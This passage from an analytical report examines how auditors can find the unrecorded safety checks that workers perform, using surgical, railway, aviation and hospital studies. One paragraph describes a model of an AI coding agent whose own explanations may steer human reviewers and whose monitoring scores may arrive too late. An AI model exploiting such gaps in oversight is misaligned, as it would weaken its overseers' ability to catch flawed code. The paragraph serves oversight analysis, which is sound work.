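| Cricothyrotomy, average of three | 49% | 13% | 27% |

Teachers may leave things out deliberately to avoid overloading a beginner, so the interviews are a better guide to what experts can recall. Before any prompting in the cricothyrotomy interviews, the surgeons described an average of 20 of the 46 steps, or 44%. After prompting, the average rose to 31, or 66%, which still left out about a third of the steps. Some of the improvement may have come from having more time to think, since the study had no comparison group that got a second attempt without prompting.

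Richard Clark and colleagues reported a similar gap in 2012, after comparing three ways of getting surgeons to describe a complex task. According to Morozova and colleagues, surgeons describing the procedure from memory omitted almost 70% of the information a novice would need, and cognitive task analysis captured more of the actions and decisions. Clark also co-wrote the colonoscopy study, so these results do not come from independent groups.

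The decisions that experts leave out are the most worrying omissions for the audit, because a catch is often a decision to stop, query or change course. The colonoscopy list includes deciding whether the bowel is clean enough, whether the patient is tolerating the procedure and how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. All three colonoscopy surgeons mentioned a smaller share of the decisions than of the steps.

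However, the evidence that experts omit decisions more than anything else is weak. Three surgeons and five decisions give only 15 chances to omit one, and 73% corresponds to 11 omissions. If one surgeon had mentioned one more decision, the figure would have fallen to 67%, below the figure for clinical knowledge. The experts explained how to perform an action even less often, only 13% of the time. This gap matters just as much to an auditor, because a designer can do little with "check the bank details" without knowing how the clerk recognises bad ones.

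These omissions limit the audit's recall. If each failure comes from losing one of the person's checks, then roughly:

recall = c × f

Here c is the share of the person's checks that the description contains, and f is the share of the resulting failures that the analyst imagines. If f is 80% and prompted interviews reveal 66% of the checks, recall is about 53%. If the analyst relies instead on how the clerk would explain the job to a trainee, and the clerk mentions only 27% of the checks, just as the surgeons mentioned only 27% of their decisions, recall falls to about 22%. Starting from losses, as in STPA, can sometimes reveal a check that nobody has described.

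The surgeons' percentages may not carry over to office work. Surgeons rely on practised hand movements that are hard to put into words, while much of what a clerk knows is facts about particular suppliers. But surgeons teach regularly, and a clerk may never have had to explain the job to anyone.

### How researchers built the complete list

All these percentages depend on the list that the researchers treated as complete. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, explain how they compiled one for cricothyrotomy in a related study at the same university. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the operation's purpose, the equipment, the reasons for and against operating, the actions and decisions, and the standards for success. Each surgeon reviewed a document based on their own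 interview. The researchers then merged the six documents and sent the result to all the surgeons for further corrections.

A list made this way includes only what its contributors reported. If all six surgeons rely on a cue without noticing it, it will not be on the list and nobody will count it as an omission. The same is true of problems none of them has met, and of anything a nurse does before the surgeon has to ask. Real omission rates could therefore be higher than the published ones.

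The list could also contain unnecessary items, because surgeons may include habits that make no difference or sincerely name a cue they don't actually use. These items would make experts look more forgetful than they are. Sullivan and colleagues found no established standard for colonoscopy to check their list against. They accept that other surgeons might have produced different results, and they had only one analyst.

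The researchers attribute the omissions to automated knowledge, meaning skills practised for so long that people no longer pay attention to the separate steps. This explanation is more convincing for colonoscopy than for cricothyrotomy, which Campbell and colleagues describe as relatively straightforward and rarely performed, even by experts. The surgeons may simply have forgotten to mention some of the cricothyrotomy items, and an auditor could recover those with a reminder.

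Campbell and colleagues also tested whether the recovered steps help learners. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to traditional teaching or teaching based on the interviews. The group taught from the interviews scored 17.75 out of 19 when performing the operation on a model, compared with 15.14 for the other group. But the scoring checklist came from the same interviews, and one of the interviewed surgeons taught the group that did better. The trial shows that people can learn steps experts tend to leave out, but it is much weaker evidence that those steps prevent harm.

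### Asking about incidents and asking more people

An audit could reasonably use better interviews than these studies did, though the evidence that this would help is limited. The auditor could ask about a particular event, as the critical decision method does, rather than about the operation in general, as Campbell and colleagues did. The auditor could also interview several people and combine their answers.

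Militello cites research in which people described an incident the same way three and five months after the first interview. In other work, incident interviews with nurses revealed expertise that was missing from their training materials, and an independent group of nurses judged the findings accurate and useful. These interviews do find real, unwritten knowledge, but it is unclear whether they find most of it, because a person can give the same incomplete account twice. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, counted 73 studies that collected data through interviews but only two that compared interviews with a gold standard for a specific procedure.

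Incident interviews can also miss the cases this audit is meant to find, in which someone's expertise prevented a problem. The Edinburgh surgeons sometimes found it hard to recall a specific situation because, they said, they didn't remember cases in which they had used their expertise to avoid complications. The invoice clerk would probably remember stopping a £40,000 payment to a fraudster, but might have forgotten most of the month's other 79 catches by the time of the interview.

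One way around this is to give people a situation to respond to. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, an interview study in anaesthesia, used scenarios of ordinary but complex work based on earlier observations. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues took 102 anesthesiologists through simulated emergencies and interviewed them about their decisions, so the approach can work with large groups. An auditor could hand the clerk 30 invoices, some with planted errors, and ask about each one the clerk held back. This avoids relying on the clerk's memory but covers only the errors the auditor thought to plant. The approach also takes time, and Morozova and colleagues dropped a simulation they had prepared because the surgeons were not available for long enough.

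A hierarchical analysis can also serve as the outline for the interview. *Understanding the Cognitive Demands, Skills, and Assessment Approaches for Endotracheal Intubation* describes interviews in which researchers went through the steps of placing a breathing tube one subtask at a time. They asked, for example, what the doctor sees or feels that shows the instrument's blade is in the right position. An auditor could go through the clerk's list the same way, asking at each line, "How would you know if this were wrong?" That should recover many of the missing cues, but only for tasks already on the list.

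Combining several experts' accounts helps. The average surgeon in the 2014 study supplied only 31 of the 46 steps even with prompting, so the full list needed more than one contributor. If each surgeon misses 34% of the steps and the misses are independent, three surgeons would all miss only about 4%, or roughly two steps in 46. But independence is as doubtful here as it was for two checks on the same invoice, because people who trained together are likely to overlook the same things. Morozova and colleagues found no contradictions among their four surgeons and suggested that working at the same hospital might explain the agreement.

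The surgical studies cannot show how much a group of experts would miss, because they measure omissions against the group's own answers. An auditor would need outside evidence, such as errors found in a sample of invoices, to find out whether everyone interviewed had overlooked the same check.

Advice on how many people to interview also varies. Morozova and colleagues followed a recommendation of three to five experts. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, guidance on assessing surgeons' performance, gives more than 15 as typical and allows three to six months for the work. A company with one invoice clerk can't combine several experts' accounts, but it could interview buyers, the person who reconciles the bank account and anyone who covers for the clerk during holidays. Those who cover may well have learned from their own mistakes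 what the procedure leaves out.

Even small studies take a lot of effort. Sullivan and colleagues estimated that their analysis of colonoscopy took about 30 hours. The results also depend on the interviewer, and *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews* notes that the knowledge needed to conduct a good interview is itself largely implicit. Two auditors could therefore interview the same clerk and produce different lists.

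### Large surveys and activity logs

Software can make it cheaper to ask many people about their work. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. Each survey began with a short spoken interview about the person's work and views on AI, and the researchers used a language model to identify common concerns in the recordings. They mainly aimed to learn which tasks workers wanted AI agents to take over and how much human involvement workers thought each task needed.

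This approach could help an auditor decide which jobs to examine first, but it would reveal little about the checks within them. Workers rated only task descriptions from a US Department of Labor database, so they could not rate any task it omitted. One task listed for credit analysts is to analyse financial data to determine the risk of lending. A worker could rate that task without mentioning the odd pattern in an applicant's accounts that makes an experienced analyst ask for more documents.

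Shao and colleagues also compared workers' answers with records of how people used the chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. Logs from that period would therefore have been a poor guide to where workers wanted agents, and they cover only work people had already brought to a chatbot.

Logs of the work are more promising. At Beech, a general practice, a log could show exactly how often receptionists dismissed the over-use alerts, which staff can only estimate in an interview. At Clover, a log might record the clerk opening the patient's file and leaving a note, but not the warning from across the room that prompted the clerk to do so. An interviewer could then ask the clerk about that unexplained pause. A language model could search the logs for similar pauses and put the same question to every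 member of staff, which would make it easier to combine many accounts. But if people neither type a cue nor know that they are using it, an analyst will probably have to watch them work to find it.

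## What observation of everyday work adds

An analyst who watches people work can find checks that those people would not think to mention in an interview. Observation is central to resilience engineering, the study of how systems keep working under varying conditions, including how people adjust. Researchers in this field usually want to know why work goes well, while an auditor wants to know what would go wrong without a particular person, but both need an accurate picture of how the work is actually done, known as work-as-done.

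### Shadowing and cued recall

The simplest method is shadowing, in which an observer accompanies someone through an ordinary shift, takes notes and asks questions at quiet moments. Airlines have a more structured version, the Line Operational Safety Audit (LOSA), in which a trained observer who knows the job records the threats and errors on a normal flight and how the crew recovers from them. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report, points out that pilots also do a lot to prevent trouble before there is any threat to record. A newer survey of British and Irish air traffic controllers covers these early actions, but only in five areas, including how controllers scan and listen.

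In cued recall, researchers record people at work and play the recording back to them. *Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management* (Holbrook, 2024) describes how NASA used this method with airline crews who had flown a simulated arrival through changing storms. The next day, the captain and first officer watched the video together. The researchers paused it after every minute and asked what each pilot had been doing and thinking. The first officer, who was the junior pilot, always answered first, which made it harder to simply agree with the captain.

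The team analysed 100 statements from one crew. A third described thinking that an observer could not easily have seen, and a fifth described useful actions that formal training did not directly cover. For example, the first officer rested an arm on the thrust levers to feel whether they were moving. On video this would look like a pilot resting an arm. A designer who replaced the levers with ones that stay still would remove the cue without knowing anyone used it. The proportions come from a single crew, and pilots can misdescribe their own thinking even with a video to help them.

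### The functional resonance analysis method

After observing the work, the analyst has to work out from the notes how one person's actions affect everyone else's. Erik Hollnagel devised the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) for this. The analyst divides a process into functions, which are activities that people, organisations or machines perform, and describes up to six aspects of each. The table applies the definitions of these aspects from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) to one of the invoice clerk's functions, confirming a supplier's new bank details.

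| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | An invoice whose bank details differ from the supplier's record |
| Output | The result | An approved invoice, or one on hold |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function starts | The company already has a record for this supplier |
| Resource | What the function uses | The supplier's old telephone number |
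| Control | What regulates the work | The written procedure |
| Time | Limits on when it happens or how long it takes | The payment run at 4 p.m. on Friday |

The output of one function can become an input, resource, control or other aspect of another. For example, the clerk gets a supplier's telephone number from the colleague who maintains the supplier records. If that colleague promptly updates a record using the details in a fraudster's email, the clerk would usually notice that the number was new, but on a busy Friday might ring it and reach the fraudster. FRAM is designed to find combinations like this, in which ordinary variations in several functions add up to a failure.

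An auditor can delete the clerk from the diagram and follow each lost output to the functions that used it. If the clerk's queries have made buyers write clearer orders, those queries belong in the diagram as a control on the buyers. This partly answers Hollnagel's objection to subtracting one person. Building the diagram can also reveal omissions. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a team that found, while building a FRAM model, that its service specification lacked several important functions.

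The diagram is only as accurate as the analyst's knowledge of the work. Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to study an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. In their model, a human reviewer receives the agent's code and the agent's explanation of it. They suggest that the explanation leads the reviewer to confirm what the agent says it intended instead of judging the code independently. Monitoring software also scores each session, but the score may arrive after the reviewer has accepted the code. They acknowledge that they relied on public documents and so modelled work-as-imagined. Someone who sat beside the reviewers for a few days could check whether they read the explanation first.

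### What Helsinki's metro drivers did besides driving

*Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011), a study of the Helsinki metro, comes close to a full counterfactual removal. The city planned to make its metro trains driverless by the end of 2014, and Hannu Karvonen and colleagues investigated what the drivers contributed and what might go wrong without them.

The researchers interviewed 12 people: three drivers, four traffic controllers and five who did both jobs. They then rode in the cab with four drivers. Each driver completed the route in silence first, so that questions would not disturb the work, and explained the work on later trips. The researchers picked out episodes they had not understood and discussed them with the participants at a workshop, using photographs and video. They also analysed the operator's log of disruptions from 2006 to 2010.

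The drivers' obvious tasks were to follow the signals and the timetable, stop at stations and operate the doors. They also did much that was harder to see. As a train entered a station, they could tell at once if anything on the platform looked wrong, and they paid special attention to children, drunk people and passengers with pushchairs. The doors would not reopen automatically once they were within 10 cm of each other, so a train could leave with someone's wrist or bag caught between them. Drivers checked the mirror for anything trapped and reopened the doors by hand.

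The table shows how the researchers learned of six of these roles. The last column is a judgment about what an ordinary task list would contain.

| What drivers did | Main source | In a task list? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed unusual behaviour on a platform at a glance | Observation, then the workshop | Only as "watch the platform" |
| Recognised false alarms by where on the track they occurred | Observation | No |
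| Told the next driver about faults and traffic at shift changes | Observation | Probably not |
| Allowed for how a long train behaves in snow and ice | Drivers' accounts | Only as "adjust to the weather" |
| Fixed small faults, such as a stuck door | Participants' accounts | Yes |
| Calmed passengers and led them out of a tunnel | Participants' accounts | Yes |

Even the researchers' own list of 19 subtasks omits recognising false alarms and the conversations at shift changes, although they discuss both elsewhere in the paper. A single line about interpreting events covers everything a driver notices outside the train. An analyst who used the list to imagine the train without its driver would know something was missing but not what to specify in its place.

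The researchers used these findings to predict problems. After automation, for example, the false alarms would go straight to traffic controllers, who might not know which ones to ignore. The plan also included no system for detecting people or objects on the track, because the equipment would not work reliably in Helsinki's weather. Without a driver, the train would carry on and hit whatever was there. The log recorded 205 unauthorised people on the track in five years, or about 41 a year. It did not record how often a driver had stopped in time, so the driver's catch probability cannot be calculated from it.

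Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they observed only four drivers, that the transport operator chose the participants, and that drivers might exaggerate the risks of a change that would make their profession obsolete. The city had promised that no driver would lose their job.

Nobody can calculate the study's recall, because Helsinki never ran the driverless trains. Railway Gazette reported that the city cancelled the project because it could not agree with the supplier, Siemens, on how to finish on time at an acceptable cost. In 2020 a court held Siemens responsible for the delays, according to DLA Piper (2020), the city transport operator's lawyers. The cancellation is therefore no evidence for or against the researchers' warnings. *Improving metro capacity and reliability*, by the operator, Kaupunkiliikenne, describes a new control system that still requires a driver in the cab.

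### Attendants on trains that can run without them

Some other metros carry staff on trains that can run unattended. Community of Metros describes research, presented in 2015, into lines at Grade of Automation 4, the level at which a train needs nobody on board. The formal definitions assume that any attendant is needed to operate the train, as on London's Docklands Light Railway, where attendants close the doors. The researchers found that some metros put attendants on every Grade 4 train for other reasons, such as customer service.

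This is weak evidence of hidden safety work, since customer service is the only reason mentioned. But an attendant hired for that purpose could also free a trapped passenger or lead people out of a tunnel. Helsinki planned something similar. RMT London Calling, a trade union site, said that 130 guards would replace the 83 drivers, and reported fears that the guards were there only to reassure the public. Guards could have taken over some of the drivers' work with passengers, but they would not have had the view from the cab, and Karvonen and colleagues doubted that staff elsewhere on the train could react in time to an obstacle.

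Automation can also create work outside the train, which an audit of the cab alone would miss. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) describes a Dutch simulation of trains that still had drivers, in which automation increased the workload of traffic and network controllers. The information from the automated trains did not fit the controllers' existing systems and procedures.

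### Counting pilots' interventions

Observers in cockpits have provided a well-known estimate of how often people keep a system safe. In 2013 a US aviation working group reported that crews dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. Jon Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at NASA, extrapolated from this to worldwide jet traffic between 2007 and 2016. According to Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*, he estimated that crews intervened nearly 49 million times over 266 million flights, or 157,000 times for each accident involving human error.

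ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from a pilots' union, includes a figure that makes it possible to reconstruct the ratio. There were about 629,000 successful flights for every accident. The calculation appears to be:

- 629,000 flights × 20% = 125,800 interventions per accident of any kind.
- If human error contributes to 80% of accidents, 125,800 ÷ 0.8 = about 157,000 interventions per accident involving human error.

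The totals do not quite match. Twenty per cent of 266 million flights is 53 million, while 49 million interventions would imply about 245 million flights. This discrepancy does not affect the ratio, which depends only on the accident rate and the two percentages. However, 80% is the top of the range that NASA gives for human error. If the true share of accidents caused by human error were 60%, the ratio would rise to about 210,000, because fewer accidents would be attributed to pilots.

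Pilots intervened in 157,000 malfunctions for each accident involving human error, but the calculation does not estimate how many of these flights would otherwise have crashed. A malfunction may be minor, or a backup system may deal with it even if the crew does nothing. If one intervention in 1,000 prevented an accident, pilots would have prevented 157 accidents for each one involving human error. At one in 157,000, they would have prevented as many accidents as they helped to cause. The actual rate could easily be higher, but it cannot be calculated from the observers' count.

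BALPA, the British pilots' union, reasonably argues that the true number of interventions is likely to be far higher because the estimate covers only malfunctions. But this does not help establish how many accidents pilots avert. The count also includes documented work, such as following a checklist after a warning light comes on, which a strict rule-follower would also do. The figure counts interventions by the crew as a whole, so it cannot show what would happen if an airline removed one of the two pilots.

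### Workarounds that remove safeguards

People also depart from procedures in ways that make work less safe. Many hospitals have nurses scan a barcode on each drug and another on the patient's wristband, and a computer warns them if the two do not match the prescription. For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) had trained pharmacy students accompany 272 nurses at four Dutch hospitals. The nurses used at least one workaround in 62.7% of the 5,793 drug administrations observed.

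In 36% of the cases with a workaround, the nurse departed from the scanning procedure, for example by not scanning at all. Another 28% were workarounds in patient scanning, often because the patient had no barcode wristband. A further 11% were workarounds in drug scanning, such as scanning several patients' medicines together or ignoring an alert. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on wards with six or more patients per nurse as on those with five or fewer.

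In earlier work on the same hospitals, van der Veen and colleagues found an association between workarounds and medication errors. This does not establish that the workarounds caused the errors, but skipping the scan removes a check. A machine that always scanned would restore that check, but it might also withhold a drug from a patient with no wristband, whereas a nurse who knows the patient could give it on time. An auditor therefore has to find out which errors each workaround stops and which it lets through.

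Some workarounds also hide errors from anyone who studies the records later. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, cites a study of nurses who avoided having to report errors by redefining what counted as an error.

### Cost, observer effects and rare events

Observation takes a lot of time. In *The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations. Part II*, Billman, Hobbs and colleagues tested a survey as a quicker way to learn how pilots adapt, with groups of 25 and 65 pilots. The answers indicated that relatively few flights went exactly to plan. A survey can reach far more people than an observer can, but it collects only what respondents notice and remember. But an audit of one job may not need a large sample. A clerk who makes 80 hidden catches a month would make about 18 in a week of shadowing.

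People may also behave differently when someone is watching. The Dutch nurses knew that the students were observing them but not exactly what the students were recording. They still used workarounds most of the time, so being watched does not necessarily make people follow the rules, although the nurses may use workarounds even more often when unobserved. An auditor could also overestimate how many errors a clerk usually catches, because the clerk may check invoices more carefully while being watched. The company's telephone records could show whether the clerk normally rings as many suppliers.

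Rare events are a more serious problem. If a fraudulent invoice arrives at random about once a month, an observer who stays for a week has about a 21% chance of seeing one. The observer may still see the check that would catch it, because the clerk also has to check honest changes of bank details. A check that the clerk makes only when something feels wrong is much harder to observe. Auditors can look for such checks by asking about past incidents, using a simulator, or studying near misses, as researchers have done at sea. One participant in the Helsinki study, for example, recalled a driver who made an emergency stop when a truck fell from a bridge onto the track, and observing four drivers' shifts was very unlikely to reveal anything similar.

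### The dispute over Safety-II

Hollnagel uses the term Safety-I for the view that safety means having as few things as possible go wrong. He contrasts it with Safety-II, in which safety means having as many things as possible go right, so successful everyday work deserves study too. Studying everyday work is especially useful where accidents are rare. The NASA report cites an estimate that a safety improvement could take up to six years to show up in the accident statistics of a system as safe as commercial aviation.

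Nancy Leveson, who devised STPA, has called Hollnagel's Safety-I a straw man. Two older methods, Human Error HAZOP and human reliability analysis, partly support her because both allow for people recovering from errors. Hollnagel's criticism is more convincing of reporting systems. NASA's researchers found that these systems capture events that reduce safety but not actions that improve it. Pilots and controllers told them that people saw adapting to routine disturbances as just part of the job.

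Another difficulty is that a good outcome does not prove that the person acted well. If a nurse skips the barcode scan but still gives the right drug, an analyst who looks only at successes could mistake the shortcut for expertise. The NASA report warns against confusing good behaviour with good results. But it also says that "Things do not go well because people follow rules and procedures". That is too sweeping, because van der Veen and colleagues cite several studies in which medication errors fell substantially after hospitals introduced barcode checks. Elsewhere the report describes Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary, which is more defensible.

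Safety-II's concepts can also be hard to apply. For *Developing a Taxonomy for Success in Commercial Pilot Behaviors*, Kiernan, Cross and Scharf interviewed airline pilots and sorted their routine behaviour into four abilities: anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning. The categories covered everything but overlapped, and the researchers concluded that a usable classification would take more work. An auditor can largely avoid this problem by recording which error the clerk's telephone call stops, without deciding whether the call counts as monitoring or responding.

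### What watching and asking each find

Observation is better at finding actions that workers consider too ordinary to mention. In Helsinki, the researchers learned about the false alarms and the exchanges at shift changes by being in the cab. Observers can also see and count things that people may prefer not to admit, such as ignoring an alert.

Automatic records can capture some everyday work on a scale that no observer could match. The NASA report describes an analysis that compared the paths of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports with the published arrival procedures. Only 12.4% of flights fully complied with both the route and the altitudes, even with an allowance of a mile to either side and 300 feet up or down. The data cannot show why the other flights deviated. Some crews may have been avoiding storms, which would be hidden safety work, while others may have had reasons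 unrelated to safety.

Someone has to ask workers why they act as they do. One captain in Holbrook's study said that the first officer's clear account of his plans showed that he was highly competent, which left the captain free to deal with a problem in the cabin. An observer would have seen the captain turn to the cabin problem but not the judgment that made it seem safe to do so. If software took over the first officer's job, the captain would need another way to judge when it was safe to deal with something else. Interviews can also cover rare events, past mistakes and what a person would do in a situation that has not yet arisen.

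The methods therefore work best together. Like the Helsinki researchers, an auditor could interview the clerk first, then watch the work, and then ask about anything still unclear.

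## How completely people can imagine failures

A team with an accurate description of the clerk's work still has to imagine what would go wrong if that work stopped. The earlier formula for recall includes the assumption that the team would think of 80% of the failures that losing the clerk's checks would cause. Tests in hospitals suggest that 80% is optimistic, and psychology experiments suggest that people often fail to notice how much a list leaves out.

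### Judging whether a list is complete

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the design. The tree sorted the reasons a car might not start into six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh called "All Other Problems". One group of students saw the full tree, and two other groups each saw a version missing three of the six main branches. The researchers warned the students that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities" and asked them how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each heading.

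People who noticed that branches were missing should have moved those branches' share into the "other" category. The last column of the table shows how large that category should have been, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Group | People | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
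| Students, without battery, fuel system and engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first pruned version, the missing branches accounted for 39% of failures, but students added only about 6 percentage points to "other". They gave the rest to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures were less likely overall. An incomplete list of failures could make an automation project look safer than it is.

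The mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, which may be too harsh. But the study had only 29 mechanics, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

The experiment did not compare answers with records of real breakdowns, so it shows that people were inconsistent but not how far their answers were from the truth. The participants were also judging someone else's list, whereas an audit team writes its own. The team still has to decide when to stop, though, and the experiment suggests that an incomplete list will look nearly finished.

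### Why extra effort can mislead

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the result. The first was availability, meaning that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, and the word "other" brings few to mind. The second was ambiguity, because a corroded cable, for example, might belong under either the battery or the starting system. The third was credibility, meaning that people might trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

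Availability, or how easily causes come to mind, was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse where the categories were unclear. The credibility of the list explained none of the effect. Telling an audit team that its list is only a draft is therefore unlikely to help much, because the team needs something that brings the missing causes to mind.

Failures that have never done visible harm are especially hard to bring to mind. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people living on flood plains struggled to imagine floods that had never occurred. Managers have a similar difficulty imagining errors that the clerk has always stopped.

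*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) suggests that making people think of more causes before they judge whether a list is complete can backfire. People who generated more reasons for a failure gave a smaller share to "other" than those who generated fewer. They found the longer list harder to produce, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other causes were rare.

Further experiments found that this feeling of difficulty influenced people who knew relatively little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the causes they recalled. Knowledge also made people more accurate, though even the better-informed did not fully correct for the missing branches. Software developers who struggle to think of a tenth way for an invoice to go wrong might conclude that there are only nine. The clerk would be less likely to make that mistake, which is a good reason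 to include the clerk on the team.

### Comparing hospital teams' lists with incident reports

Hospitals have tested this step more directly through failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure for severity, probability and ease of detection. The audit is narrower, but both methods depend on people in a meeting thinking of what could go wrong.

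For *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012), Shebl, Franklin and Barber recruited one team at each of two large English teaching hospitals. The teams listed ways that staff could fail when prescribing, giving and monitoring two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then searched three years of incident reports from the same hospitals and found 22 within the scope of the analysis. The teams had listed the type of failure in 13 of them, or 59%. Of the nine they missed, seven were omitted doses, the most common type of failure in the reports, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route (the way a drug enters the body).

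All 22 incidents happened before or around the time the teams met, so the teams did not have to predict anything new. One might have expected staff who worked with these drugs to know that patients sometimes missed a dose.

The teams also seem to have missed failures more because they didn't imagine them than because they described the work poorly. A researcher shadowed pharmacists for two weeks, watched nurses give the drugs, and found the same main steps that the teams had mapped. The teams knew that nurses gave the antibiotics, but did not list a nurse failing to give one as a possible failure. If an audit team also imagines 59% of the failures, and prompted interviews reveal 66% of the clerk's checks, recall is about 39%, down from 53% under the earlier assumption that the team imagines 80%.

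The 59% figure is rough because it comes from only 22 incidents, which gives a margin of error from about 39% to 77% even if the incidents are independent. Incident reports also omit most errors, as they did in the Sydney hospitals. Shebl and colleagues cite comparisons in which reports captured about 6% of adverse events and 1% of prescribing errors. The share of all failures that people imagined could be higher or lower than 59%, depending on whether the unreported ones were easier to imagine.

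Three tests in radiotherapy produced similar results. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, compared a seven-person team's list of possible failures with two years of incidents in lung cancer treatment. They also cite a test by Yang and colleagues at another centre. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, drew up their list before collecting 15 months of reports, so theirs is the closest of the three to a test of prediction.

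| Test | Relevant incident reports | Reports the list covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues, antibiotics | 22 | 13 | 59% |
| Yang and colleagues, radiotherapy | 33 | 20 | 61% |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom, radiotherapy | 38 | 25 | 66% |
| Kornek and colleagues, radiotherapy | 133 | 91 | 68% |

These shares count reports, so one common failure can make a list look much more complete than it is. In the study by Kornek and colleagues, 68 of the 91 matching reports concerned a single failure, in which staff had missed, mislabelled or wrongly outlined an organ they needed to protect from radiation. Without that failure, the list covered 23 of the remaining 65 reports, or 35%.

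Counting types of failure gives a similar result. The reports matched 11 of the 23 failures on the original list, and the researchers used the unmatched reports to identify 16 new ones. If all 16 count as real failures, recall by type was 11 out of 27, or 41%. This figure could be too low, because some of the 16 were only possible contributors to a reported event. It could also be too high, because the reporting screen gave staff a button for each failure already on the list, which probably made those failures easier to report.

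The tests gave conflicting results on whether teams miss the serious failures. Yang and colleagues, and later Gilmore and Rowbottom, scored the unlisted failures as minor. Kornek and colleagues found no significant difference in risk score between the original failures and the new ones, which included treating a patient with the wrong plan. An audit team therefore can't assume it has thought of the worst cases.

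### What two teams find separately

In an earlier study, Shebl and colleagues compared the two antibiotic teams' lists with each other. According to Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, the teams mapped the process in similar ways, but few risks appeared on both lists, and the teams gave those shared risks different severity scores. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, also summarises the study as showing that separate groups failed to reach similar conclusions.

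Potts and colleagues compared two methods of finding risks at a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two teams of five, matched by profession, had the same description of the work and the same facilitators. One team used a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72 risks in six hours. The other used the Structured What If Technique, a form of guided brainstorming, and found 61 in two hours. Fewer than half of the risks on either list appeared on the other. The lists also overlapped little with the risks the service already knew about from incident investigations, staff interviews and board meetings.

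An auditor can use this sort of overlap to estimate what both teams missed. Suppose one team lists 12 failures that could follow from removing the invoice clerk, a second team lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10 failures, which suggests that its recall is about 60%. If its 12 failures are 60% of the total, there are about 20 in all:

estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ failures on both = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

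Together the teams listed 16 different failures, so about four are still missing.

Using the overlap between two teams' lists to estimate how many failures both missed assumes that the teams work independently and that every failure is equally easy to think of. Both teams will probably miss the same difficult ones, so the true number missing is likely to be higher than the estimate. Unrealistic entries inflate the estimate, because two teams are unlikely to invent the same one and the estimate rises as overlap falls.

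Someone also has to decide which entries match. When two of the researchers separately matched the warfarin lists, they reached only moderate agreement at first. For example, one team had listed "Patient is unaware of invite" as a single risk, while the other had split it by who sent the invitation.

With those reservations, the overlap of less than half between the two warfarin teams' findings suggests that neither team found most of the risks. Adding a second team is therefore likely to improve an audit more than giving the first team more time to meet.

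### Acts that nobody performs

Many of the failures that teams did not foresee were omissions or delays. These made up seven of the nine misses in the antibiotic study. Of the 13 incidents that Gilmore and Rowbottom's team missed, six were delays, two were scans that staff failed to take, and one was a failure to tell a patient about a treatment change. The researchers recall that the team's discussions had focused on "erroneous actions, rather than nonactions and delays". However, most of the 16 new failures that Kornek and colleagues identified were wrong actions, such as choosing the wrong scanning protocol, and only about five involved something missing or late.

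People probably overlook omissions partly because a process map lists actions. A team that reads "give the antibiotic" can easily picture a nurse giving the wrong drug, the wrong amount or the right drug to the wrong patient. If nobody gives the drug, there is no event to picture, and the harm may not appear until much later. Gilmore and Rowbottom suggest that scoring also played a part, because it encourages teams to focus on measurable physical harm. A delay, for example, may distress a patient without changing the radiation dose.

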